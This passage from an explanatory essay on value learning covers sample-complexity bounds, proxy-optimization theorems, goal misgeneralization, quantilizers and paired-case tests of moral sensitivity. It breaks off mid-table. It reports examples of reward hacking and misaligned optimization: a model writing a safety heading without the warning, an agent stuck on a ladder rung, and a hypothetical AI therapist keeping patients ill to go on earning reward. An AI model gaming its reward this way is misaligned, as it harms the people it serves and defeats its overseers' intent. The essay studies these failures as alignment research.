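The arithmetic is right, but the theorem does not support the conclusion, because it gives a sufficient number of demonstrations and a learner may need far fewer. The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε is an absolute amount. At γ = 0.99 the highest possible value is 100, so the tolerance is 0.1% of that maximum.

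*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, a later paper by Syed and Schapire, also removes most of the dependence on k, the number of features. Abbeel and Ng's proof limits the combined error across all features, so each estimate has to become more accurate as features are added. But because the weights add up to at most 1, the error in value cannot exceed the largest error in any one feature. The number of demonstrations needed then grows only with the logarithm of k. Syed and Schapire believe this also holds for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

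| Calculation | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Post's settings, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Post's settings, γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, true 10% tolerance | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, true 10% tolerance | 11,000 | 19,000 |

The last row ignores some smaller sources of error. In it, a hundred times as many features require only 1.8 times as many demonstrations.

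In practice, learners can need even fewer demonstrations. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the post's settings would require about a billion demonstrations, but a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. In another, the algorithm imitated five driving styles after a two-minute demonstration of each. However, these results are about matching the expert's performance in the same environment, which doesn't require recovering the expert's values. They also assume that the learner already has the right list of features.

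For preference comparisons, the number of dimensions matters more. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) proved in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that with d features and n comparisons, the best achievable squared error is proportional to d/n. If only k of the features matter, it is proportional to k log(d/k)/n, even when the learner doesn't know which ones. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the learner needs about 20 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants. So the post is right that few relevant dimensions help. But the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, so complex values take many comparisons to learn but can still be learned.

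Yao and colleagues measure error only on the pairs of answers in their data. If the two answers in a pair never differ in some feature, the learner can give that feature any weight without increasing the measured error.

### Few dimensions can need a long description

Commenters on the post discussed another kind of evidence that values are simple. Language models trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start to behave badly in many other ways, and one or a few internal directions often control the change. One commenter inferred that a model's understanding of morality occupies a very small part of its internal space.

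Another commenter objected that such a direction works only because of everything else the model knows. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one 16-bit number. The direction indicates how strongly the concept applies, while the rest of the network determines what the concept is.

The defender of the inference accepted much of this but proposed an upper limit on the description length of a decent approximation of goodness. The defender argued that a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains such an approximation along with everything else it has learned, so the approximation takes at most 8 gigabytes. That limit is about four billion times the length of a 16-bit number.

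A value representation can have few dimensions and still require a lot of information to place an answer on them. For example, whether an answer omits a fatal drug interaction is one dimension, and recording the result takes one bit. But judging the answer requires knowing which interactions are fatal. There are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 drugs, and if no rule predicted which pairs were fatal, a full list would take up to 499,500 bits. Similarly, a reward model reduces every answer to a single score, but the values behind that score can still be complex.

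The objection leaves room for a weaker version of the post's argument. A language model can learn about drug interactions from medical texts before it sees any preference data. A few comparisons may then be enough to teach it that fatal omissions are bad, because they only have to identify a concept it already has. This fails for any distinction that the model's vectors do not contain. A single direction for "good" may also mix several kinds of good.

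A commenter also questioned the role of evolution. Even if the brain's built-in rewards are simple, a person's values depend on a lifetime of complicated experience, so a short description of the rewards does not imply a short description of the values.

### Variance and importance

A dimension can explain little variance because people agree about it. Suppose half of all patients like short answers and half like long ones, with weights of 1 and −1, while every patient gives a weight of 10 to avoiding poison. The variance across patients is 1 for length and 0 for poison. An analysis of how patients differ would put length first and leave poison out, even though every patient cares ten times as much about avoiding poison as about length.

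Variance can also be low because the answers rarely differ. A code that merges the medical assistant's harmless answer C with D still explains 97% of the variance in value across the assistant's answers. Similarly, when a limited number of bits went to the values that varied most, safety got none.

High variance does not guarantee usefulness. In Luo and colleagues' larger model, the best single layer for linguistic creativity ranked 37th by variance. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites a result from *Alignment is Localized* in which four components with about 15% of the variance reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training. This is evidence that a few directions can have a large effect, but also that share of variance is a poor guide to which directions matter.

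### What would settle the question

A dataset may seem to have few dimensions because people care about few things, or because the answers they compared differ in few ways. The post proposes checking whether predictions stop improving after a certain number of comparisons, about 150 for ten dimensions. This check can't distinguish between the two explanations, because predictions would level off in either case.

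Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that ordinary datasets can miss even well-known dimensions. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, offering answers that ranged from secular to traditional, or from valuing self-expression to valuing economic and physical security. These are the two main dimensions of variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. People's choices varied widely in every country, but the English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive ends, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

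When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. Asking in a single request for four answers with diverse values raised that rate to 60%.

The researchers then had GPT-4o simulate a rater who always favoured one of the four values, and trained models on its choices. When the rater chose between independently written answers, even from 21 different models, the trained models expressed that value more strongly than the originals only about half the time, close to chance. When it chose between deliberately varied answers, most did so 70–90% of the time. The prompts and the simulated rater were the same, so the difference came from the answers.

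A similar experiment with human raters could test whether a few dimensions are enough:

1. List distinctions that might matter, including rare dangers and points on which nearly everyone agrees. Movva and colleagues' method can help, because it separates the preferences a dataset is able to measure from those its raters express.
2. For the same prompts, collect ordinary pairs of answers and pairs that differ in one listed distinction. Among 10,000 random pairs from the medical assistant, only about 8 would compare C with D, so the researchers would have to write such pairs on purpose.
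3. Have people from the same population judge both sets. Point out the planted difference to some of them, so that a flaw nobody noticed is not mistaken for one nobody minds.
4. Find the few directions that best predict choices on the ordinary pairs, then test them on the planted pairs with new raters. Report the accuracy for each distinction separately.

| What predicts choices on the planted pairs | Interpretation |
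|---|---|
| The original directions and weights | A few dimensions are enough for the listed distinctions |
| The original directions with new weights | The directions are enough, but ordinary data gave them the wrong weights |
| Only a model with added directions | Ordinary data seldom exercised the other dimensions |
| No linear scoring layer, although informed raters agree | The model's vectors have nearly merged the cases, or do not represent the distinction linearly |

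Agreement with the original model would matter only for distinctions on the list. In the last case, the developers would have to change the scoring layer or retrain the model that produces the vectors, because collecting more comparisons for the same layer would not help.

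## What happens to merged cases under optimization and in new situations

Merging the medical assistant's harmless answer C with D, which omits a fatal drug interaction, added an average squared error of only 0.10, because D made up one answer in a thousand. That was D's frequency before any selection among the assistant's answers. Once a system picks answers by their scores, the scores determine how common each answer is.

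### When the system picks the answer

Suppose the assistant can write either A or B in 60% of cases, and only C or D in the rest. Without selection, it writes D in 0.1% of cases, so the expected harm is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points per case. Now suppose a system picks the answer with the highest score after a small penalty for effort. C and D have the same score, but D takes slightly less effort because it leaves out the advice to ask a pharmacist. The system therefore always picks D over C, and the expected harm rises to 0.4 × 10 = 4 points per case. It also always picks A over B, which adds 0.3 points per case, but the average value of its answers still falls from 2.09 to −1.6.

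If C and D have identical codes, even the smallest effort penalty gives D the higher total score, because D takes less effort. If the codes are nearly identical and C scores 0.04 higher before the penalty, D comes out ahead when it saves more than 0.04 points of effort.

Merging A with B looked slightly worse on average, with an error of 0.15. But the loss from that merger under selection is at most 0.6 points per case, which would occur if the system always picked B when it could have picked A.

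D's rarity makes the merger more dangerous. If C and D were equally common, their shared score would be −5, and the system would avoid both whenever it had a tolerable alternative. Because D is rare, it hardly lowers the shared score, so D scores almost the same as a harmless answer. This does no damage where A or B is available, since both score higher. A merger becomes harmful under selection when the shared score is the highest available.

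### Attributes that the score leaves out

A score can also merge cases by ignoring something people value, so that states of the world that differ only in that respect score the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what happens to the ignored attributes when a system optimizes such a score as far as it can. They assume the following:

- A state of the world has several attributes, each with a lowest possible level, and people's utility rises with every one of them.
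- Resources are limited. Each state has a cost that rises continuously with every attribute, and the system can reach only states within the budget.
- The system maximizes a proxy, a stand-in for utility that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

If the state of the world converges as the proxy approaches its maximum, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy, so the system had not yet maximized it.

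One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. None of the four levels can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, for a total of 16. If the system maximizes only revenue plus quality, it may pass through the best possible state, 5, 5, 5 and 5, with a total of 20, but it ends at 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, with a total of 14.1.

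People don't always end up worse off when omitted attributes reach their minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that there is no limit to how large the loss can be if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result requires compactness, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or very bad.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In Neth's main example, the attributes are happiness x and beauty y, and the true value is x + y. Neither attribute can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the true value from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 if the starting point is (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it isn't enough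 to determine whether optimization will leave people worse off than before. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every reachable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Full optimization drives that attribute to its minimum, so when the condition holds, optimization must leave people worse off. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition, but the start at (2, 2) doesn't.

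Neth also objects that a proxy can be simpler than human values and still respond to every attribute. Someone who doesn't know how much weight to give happiness and beauty might add them up, and the theorem about omitted attributes doesn't apply to such a proxy.

Errors of this kind can be mild. If the true value in Neth's example were 2x + y and the system maximized x + y, it would reach a true value of 9.97 out of a possible 10.21. But such errors can also be as bad as leaving a value out. If the true value is x + y and the proxy counts happiness twenty times as much as beauty, the system ends with no beauty.

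### How small an error can be enough

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up Neth's objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and study proxies that are nearly right. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it ever more strongly, by any method, lowers the expected true value to that of the worst state.

Their simplest model has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the proxy differs from human values in at most a given share of states. If people consider no state perfect (a value of 1), a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee whenever the share allows at least one error. The proof uses a proxy that matches human values everywhere except the worst state, which it assigns a value of 1. A strong optimizer then chooses that state.

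They illustrate this with a railway junction, where an AI system sets the switches for two trains.

| Setting | Human value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is correct for three of the four settings. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and a proxy could be correct for all but one of them and still cause a crash.

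A proxy is catastrophic only if it undervalues every perfect state and overvalues a terrible one, so catastrophe requires more errors when more states are perfect. If 50 of 1,000 states are perfect and people's values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy must have at least 51 errors.

In a continuous world, Cross and colleagues allow the proxy to be off by a small amount in most cases and by more in a small share of them. However strict both limits are, some proxy that meets them is catastrophic, because it can have a spike at the worst state that is too narrow for the test to exclude.

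Their answer to Neth concerns proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. If the reachable levels of the attributes are bounded, the relevant states are those on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Such a proxy can lead the system to a state worth η or less, under every method of optimization, exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less. For example, a restaurant's AI system whose proxy rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

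Keeping every attribute provides some protection, because the system at least ends on the frontier. In Neth's example, the worst points on the frontier are worth 4.25, so optimizing a proxy that rises with both attributes can't lead to an outcome worth less than that. A proxy that doesn't rise with both could lead to (0, 0).

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The spike in their proof is unnatural, and estimating its probability would require assumptions about which functions training tends to find. But compression makes one kind of error more likely than a random spike. If crashes are a thousand times rarer than trains going straight, a code that merges the two gives both a score of about 0.899. Both still have the highest score at the junction, so a small saving in effort could determine whether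 the outcome is a safe passage or a crash.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and give conditions under which a very capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its reward function contains a great deal of information about human values. Their lower limit on that information has the form

bits ≥ D(V, v) / p.

V is the lowest acceptable average value, and v is a small number that reflects how little value results when a very capable system optimizes an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities V and v. The highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable system can bring about a given outcome on request is p. With V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward function needs at least D/p = 4 million bits, or 4 million comparisons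 at one bit each. The division by p accounts for the fact that a list of good outcomes is useless if none is attainable, so the reward function has to identify many alternatives.

The bound assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is far from true of human values. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend it to known groups of outcomes that share the same value, so that merging within a group is safe and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this may hardly lower the bound, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if a capable system can almost always reach even one group, such as the outcomes that leave the world much as it is, the bound falls to about 4 bits. How alarming the result is therefore depends on how people's values group outcomes.

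### Means mistaken for ends

People choose some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to, and a record of choices can merge the two. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, in which case an assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike the taste and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

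Preference learning easily confuses these cases. When raters compare two short stretches of behaviour, they tend to favour the one that ends in a more promising position. The standard method assumes that they judge only what happened during the stretch, so it treats reaching the promising position as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues proved that if raters' choices follow Marklund and colleagues' model, and the method has unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward of each state equals its long-run value plus a constant.

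In the earlier example of a patient who is examined and then recovers, a bonus of 4.5 for the examination was harmless because a later deduction cancelled it. If a reward model learns the bonus but not the deduction, one examination followed by recovery is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.5, while examining the patient forever is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45.

Their main example shows how small the confusion can be. A system moves between three states:

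1. In the waiting state it earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1%.
2. In the preparatory state it earns −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal.
3. At the goal it earns a large reward, say 1,000, and then returns to the waiting state.

Always moving on earns about 9.8 per step on average. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 50 to the preparatory state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Staying in that state then earns 50 per step under the learned reward, while moving on earns 10.3. The system therefore stays, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the worst possible.

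An agent gets stuck preparing for a goal only if it can rarely reach the goal and can stay in the preparatory state or easily return to it. Both conditions held in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking patients with obsessive compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for one minute, because each success earns a reward and a cured patient would stop coming. Their theorem about slightly confusing means with ends covers only the three-state example, and they expect real reward models to fit their definition of slight confusion only loosely.

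### Features that separate after training

If two features always occur together in training, the data cannot show which one matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misspecification, where the stated goal is a poor proxy, from goal misgeneralization, where a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct in every training example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if training fits two substantially different goals equally well, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations.

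The best-known experiment, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept its skill at avoiding obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

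A later replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a little variety in coin placement was enough to prevent this. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. This is encouraging for cases where developers know which features coincide and can easily separate them, but it helps less with a feature that nobody has thought of.

*Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes another of the original experiments, which combined this problem with the confusion of means and ends. Agents learned to collect keys and open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they still collected all the keys, although half were useless.

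Language models can make similar mistakes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent that was told to reach a goal in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and succeeded every time. When there were two equally short routes and one contained a key that opened nothing, it tended to favour the route with the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt. The preference didn't lengthen the agent's path here, but the experiment shows that an agent can understand a means and still be drawn to it when it serves no purpose.

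Predicting which feature an agent will follow is still an open problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in mazes to pursue objects with a particular colour and shape, sometimes with a second goal object in a later stage of training. It then tests a model that uses the agents' training history to predict their preferences in unfamiliar situations.

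A language model trained on a reward model's scores can itself separate features that used to occur together. If safety warnings always appeared under the heading "Important" and the reward model learned to reward only the heading, the language model can get the full score by writing the heading without the warning.

### Limited optimization

One response is to limit how far a system moves from its usual behaviour. Developers often do this by penalizing divergence between the new answer probabilities and the original ones. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where a larger λ means stronger optimization. In the table, D scores 0.1 points higher than C because it saves effort, and the assistant can write C or D in 40% of cases, as before.

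| λ | Share of D where only C or D is possible | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2.09 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2.38 |
| 20 | 2% | 2.33 |
| 40 | 12% | 1.92 |
| 60 | 50% | 0.39 |
| 100 | 98% | −1.53 |

Mild optimization helps because it mostly replaces B with A. Strong optimization adds almost nothing to that gain and makes D common. Marklund and colleagues (2026) call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. They proved that, under a weak condition, even a proxy with very little information about human values can improve on uninformed behaviour if the optimization is weak enough. But the right strength depends on errors in the score that developers don't know about.

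Cross and colleagues recommend considering quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top share q of actions instead of taking the best one. If it weights actions by how often the system would ordinarily take them, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. For the medical assistant with q = 0.1, the expected harm from D can rise from 0.01 to at most 0.1, and the average value is 2.3. This limit holds even though C and D share a code, because it depends only on how rare D originally was. With q = 0.01, the harm can reach 1 point per case. A quantilizer is therefore only as safe as the ordinary behaviour it starts from, and it gives up most answers that are far better than usual.

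Developers can also stop optimizing when results get worse, which Neth considers a plausible remedy. But they have to notice the decline, and harm may appear late or have other causes. A patient who follows answer D may die at home without anyone connecting the death to the assistant. Miao and colleagues' distance measure wouldn't help if D and C share a code, because it would give both answers the same distance.

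### Several hypotheses and questions to people

A system can also keep every goal that fits its training data until evidence distinguishes them. *CoinRun* (2023) tested an agent called ACE, which trained on levels with the coin at the right end, then kept learning without reward information on levels where the coin had moved. ACE turned back for the coin where a standard agent stayed stuck. The standard agent still got the coin in 59% of the new levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The researchers think this difference may come only from avoiding hazards.

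For a language model, one hypothesis might be that raters want safety warnings and another that they want the heading "Important". An answer with both satisfies either hypothesis, so the system can prefer it until it learns more. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends a related test, in which developers train the system on some proxies for what people want and check it on others held out of training. But Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody can measure.

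When the hypotheses disagree, the system can ask its designers about the outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues suggest this so that the reward function doesn't have to be right from the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version in which people regularly update the proxy. The people compare how much utility each attribute adds for a given amount of resources. In the recommendation example, revenue and quality each add seven times as much as diversity and well-being do at the start. All four add the same amount when each is at 5, and people who updated the proxy often enough could stop at that point.

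Freezing the omitted attributes also prevents the loss, but in this example it prevents any gain too, because all the resources are already in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that combining the two methods reaches the best state. At each update, the proxy includes the attributes where resources currently add the most and the least utility, and the system holds the others fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that.

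Questions about particular cases are easier to answer. Someone watching CoinRun could say whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level. But the person has to notice the difference, and raters who overlook the missing advice in D would answer at random. A better question would state that only one answer tells the patient to ask a pharmacist.

The system can ask that question only if its code records the difference. If C and D share a code, every hypothesis assigns them the same value, so someone who reads the original answers would have to raise it.

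## Testing a model with paired cases

People who can read the original answers can check whether a model has merged two cases by giving it both and comparing the outputs. A sensitivity test changes a morally relevant feature and checks that the output changes, which can reveal a distinction the model has lost. An invariance test changes only irrelevant features and checks that the output stays the same, which can reveal an irrelevant distinction the model has kept.

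*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted both tests from software engineering for programs that process language. The tests are convenient because the tester doesn't have to know the right output. For example, a tester may not know whether answer D, which omits a fatal drug interaction, deserves −10 or −50, but can still say that it should score below the harmless answer C.

### Why one kind of test is not enough

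A model can pass every invariance test by giving every answer the same score. If it instead gives every text a different random score, it passes every sensitivity test that only requires the score to change, and about half of those that specify a direction. The table shows how three crude models would do on four pairs. The filler in the table is an irrelevant sentence as long as the advice missing from D.

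| What the model scores | D scores below C | D with filler scores below C | C scores the same in American spelling | C scores the same with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant score) | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Number of words | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Presence of "pharmacist" | passes | passes | passes | passes |

A model that just counts words passes the first test only because D is shorter than C. A model that just looks for the word "pharmacist" passes all four tests, so testers need a fifth pair to expose this shortcut, such as "Ask a pharmacist before you take the new drug" and the same sentence with "after". Good results rule out only the shortcuts that testers wrote pairs to detect.

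Correcting one kind of failure can cause the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that image classifiers trained to ignore tiny changes also ignored small changes that altered what people saw in the picture. Ordinary networks can have this fault too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations, so the network merged the original and altered images in the strict sense.

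### Building a pair

Ideally, the two cases differ in only one feature. *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields* (2026) starts from a harmful request and changes what the request would enable someone to do, while keeping the topic, the things mentioned and the phrasing as similar as possible. It also calls for several versions of each request, to separate reactions to the harm from reactions to the wording. Researchers also use such pairs to locate components inside models, as in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026).

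Writing pairs by hand is slow, so Srivastava, Singh and colleagues had a language model do it in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). The model listed the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrote an answer to make one of them better or worse. For the invariance pairs, the researchers attached two answers to an unrelated question and labelled them a tie. Training a reward model on the pairs raised its average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points and its accuracy on safety by up to 13.2 points.

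They acknowledge that a rewrite only approximates a change in one feature, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The ties are questionable too. Two answers about drugs are equally useless to someone asking about gardening, but if one contains dangerous advice, they may not be equally good.

Testers should also vary a feature in more than one context. In the earlier hospital example, asking for consent slightly lowered the value of taking a temperature and greatly raised the value of an amputation. A tester who varied consent only for harmless acts might conclude that it is irrelevant.

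### MORPH-1K

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) presents MORPH-1K, the largest invariance test of moral sensitivity so far. Built from 1,000 short stories, it measures whether models pick out the same morally relevant features when a story contains distractions.

A language model wrote 4,532 stories on themes drawn from five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers selected 1,000, split evenly among personal, professional and societal settings and dealings with outsiders. In one story, Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her ageing relatives instead of dividing the work at the family's New Year ritual.

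There were three kinds of distraction, making five conditions in all:

- A short emotional anecdote came before the story. It was unpleasant, neutral or pleasant, and each of these was a separate condition.
- A language model added irrelevant details to the story itself, such as a ticking clock and a spoon tapping a glass.
- An unrelated conversation with a chatbot came first.

Eight models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version three times. The researchers pooled the three lists, then used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to compare the features from the plain and distracting versions. Their measure was cosine similarity,

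cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Each feature got the similarity of its closest match in the other list, and the score for the story was the average over its features.

To set a floor for each model's similarity scores, Kilov and colleagues compared its lists for 500 pairs of unrelated stories. The average similarity was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. With distractions, the models averaged 0.80 to 0.86, and each model's average was at least about 0.16 above its floor in every condition. The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition. The researchers conclude that distractions affect how finely models divide up their lists more than what the lists mean.

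They warn that a model giving the same generic list for every story would look perfectly invariant. Their floor partly guards against this, because such a model would also score 1 on unrelated stories and so could not exceed its own floor. The floor therefore works as a sensitivity test, but it is very easy to pass because the unrelated stories differ in almost everything.

The average can also hide the loss of a single feature. Suppose nine of a list's ten features have close matches in the other list, at 0.87, and the tenth is missing from it, so its best match is only 0.61. The average is 0.844, well within the range that the models achieved. Even if nine of the ten were missing, the average would be 0.636, still above a floor of 0.61. The actual scores are far too high for losses that large to be common, but they can't rule out the loss of one important feature. Comparing the three lists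 for the same plain story with each other would have set a stricter standard.

### Two less encouraging studies

Earlier results were worse. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), members of the public compared answers from six models with answers from lay people. On 12 published stories, four models did better than the lay people at identifying morally relevant features. On 12 new stories with irrelevant details and less loaded language, three did worse. The gaps were modest. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the weakest model's answers would beat a lay person's about 41% of the time. The models were also compared with the best human answer to each story, as chosen by the researchers. The two sets of stories were different, so the decline may not have come from the irrelevant details alone.

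In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed emotional anecdotes or pictures before moral questions and measured the probability of each verdict. In cases with a clearly right action, an unpleasant anecdote made Llama-3.2-3B 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. A neutral anecdote caused at least two thirds of that drop, so most of it came from adding any text. But when judging other people's behaviour, Gemma-3-4B was 53 percentage points more likely to answer "wrong" after an unpleasant anecdote than after a neutral one. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

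| | Kilov and colleagues (2025) | Shaw and colleagues | MORPH-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | features, weights, reasons and conclusions | verdicts | features |
| Standard | lay people's answers | same model without the distraction | same model without the distraction |
| Models | six from 2024–25 | mostly 3–4 billion parameters | eight from early 2026, reasoning at length |

The results from MORPH-1K and from Shaw and colleagues can both be right, because a model can list the same considerations and weigh them differently. The models also differ greatly in ability, and Shaw and colleagues found smaller effects in GPT-4.1 than in the small models.

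The position of the distraction also matters. MORPH-1K borrowed its anecdotes from Shaw and colleagues, but its prompts put them before the question "What are the morally relevant features in the following story?", which shows the model where the story begins. In one of Shaw and colleagues' tests, the anecdote ran straight into the dilemma, joined by the word "Later", as if both had happened to the same person. MORPH-1K's added details are a fairer comparison because they are inside the story, and with them the average similarity was still 0.79 to 0.86.

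Any test of verdicts also has to allow for models giving different verdicts when the same case is repeated. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from an online forum. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of the unedited dilemmas, so the researchers treat the changes after trivial edits as mostly noise. But they counted an unedited dilemma as inconsistent if any of three runs differed, while they compared only one run of each edited version with the usual verdict. When disagreement is rare, this overstates the noise by a factor of about three, so the trivial edits probably did have a small effect.

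### Whether similarity can miss a decisive difference

MORPH-1K's conclusion depends on its embedding model, and sentences with opposite meanings often have highly similar embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to how embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed by two unimportant words had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

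Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check meant to raise an alarm when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. The check missed all 56 harmful changes. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the similarity was still 0.96. The check also raised no alarm for the 15 faithful rewrites, so a test of invariance alone would have given it a perfect score.

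Part of the trouble is that reversing an instruction usually takes one word, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. Frias therefore built 80 pairs in which the wording was either close or distant and the decision either the same or opposite. When the wording was equally close, the two best embedding models scored a paraphrase as more similar than a reversal 79–90% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The embedding model in the deployed check was close to chance overall. So some embeddings keep the distinction between paraphrase and reversal, but a fixed similarity cut-off is a poor way to detect it.

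MORPH-1K may not have missed anything, since its embedding model may do better than the ones Frias tested. Kilov and colleagues checked that the measure can detect large failures, and a model with half a billion parameters scored at or below the floor in several conditions. A more relevant check would delete or reverse a single important feature in a model's list and test whether the score falls outside its normal range.

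### Grammar and compressed models

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ran an invariance test on refusals. They put 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects into eight grammatical forms. In all 16 models, refusal of harmful requests depended partly on the grammatical form. Yet a simple classifier using the models' internal vectors correctly distinguished harmful from harmless requests about 70% of the time in every form. The models had kept the distinction about equally well in each form, but grammar affected whether they acted on it. Testing outputs alone would not have distinguished this fault from one in which the models' internal vectors had merged harmful and harmless requests.

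The researchers traced the problem to training data in which most requests were commands. When they trained a model on safety examples with more varied grammar, it refused harmful requests far more reliably in most grammatical forms, but less reliably when they were plain commands. The harmless requests are an essential control because a model that refused everything would also respond the same way to every grammatical form.

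Paired cases can also show whether a model loses distinctions when engineers shrink it. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, built 420 pairs of harmful and harmless inputs for models that read both text and images. In 226 pairs only the text differs, in 150 only the image, and in 44 the harmful text appears inside the image. They compressed LLaVA either by pruning, which removes weights, or by quantization, which stores them less precisely.

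| Version of the model | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
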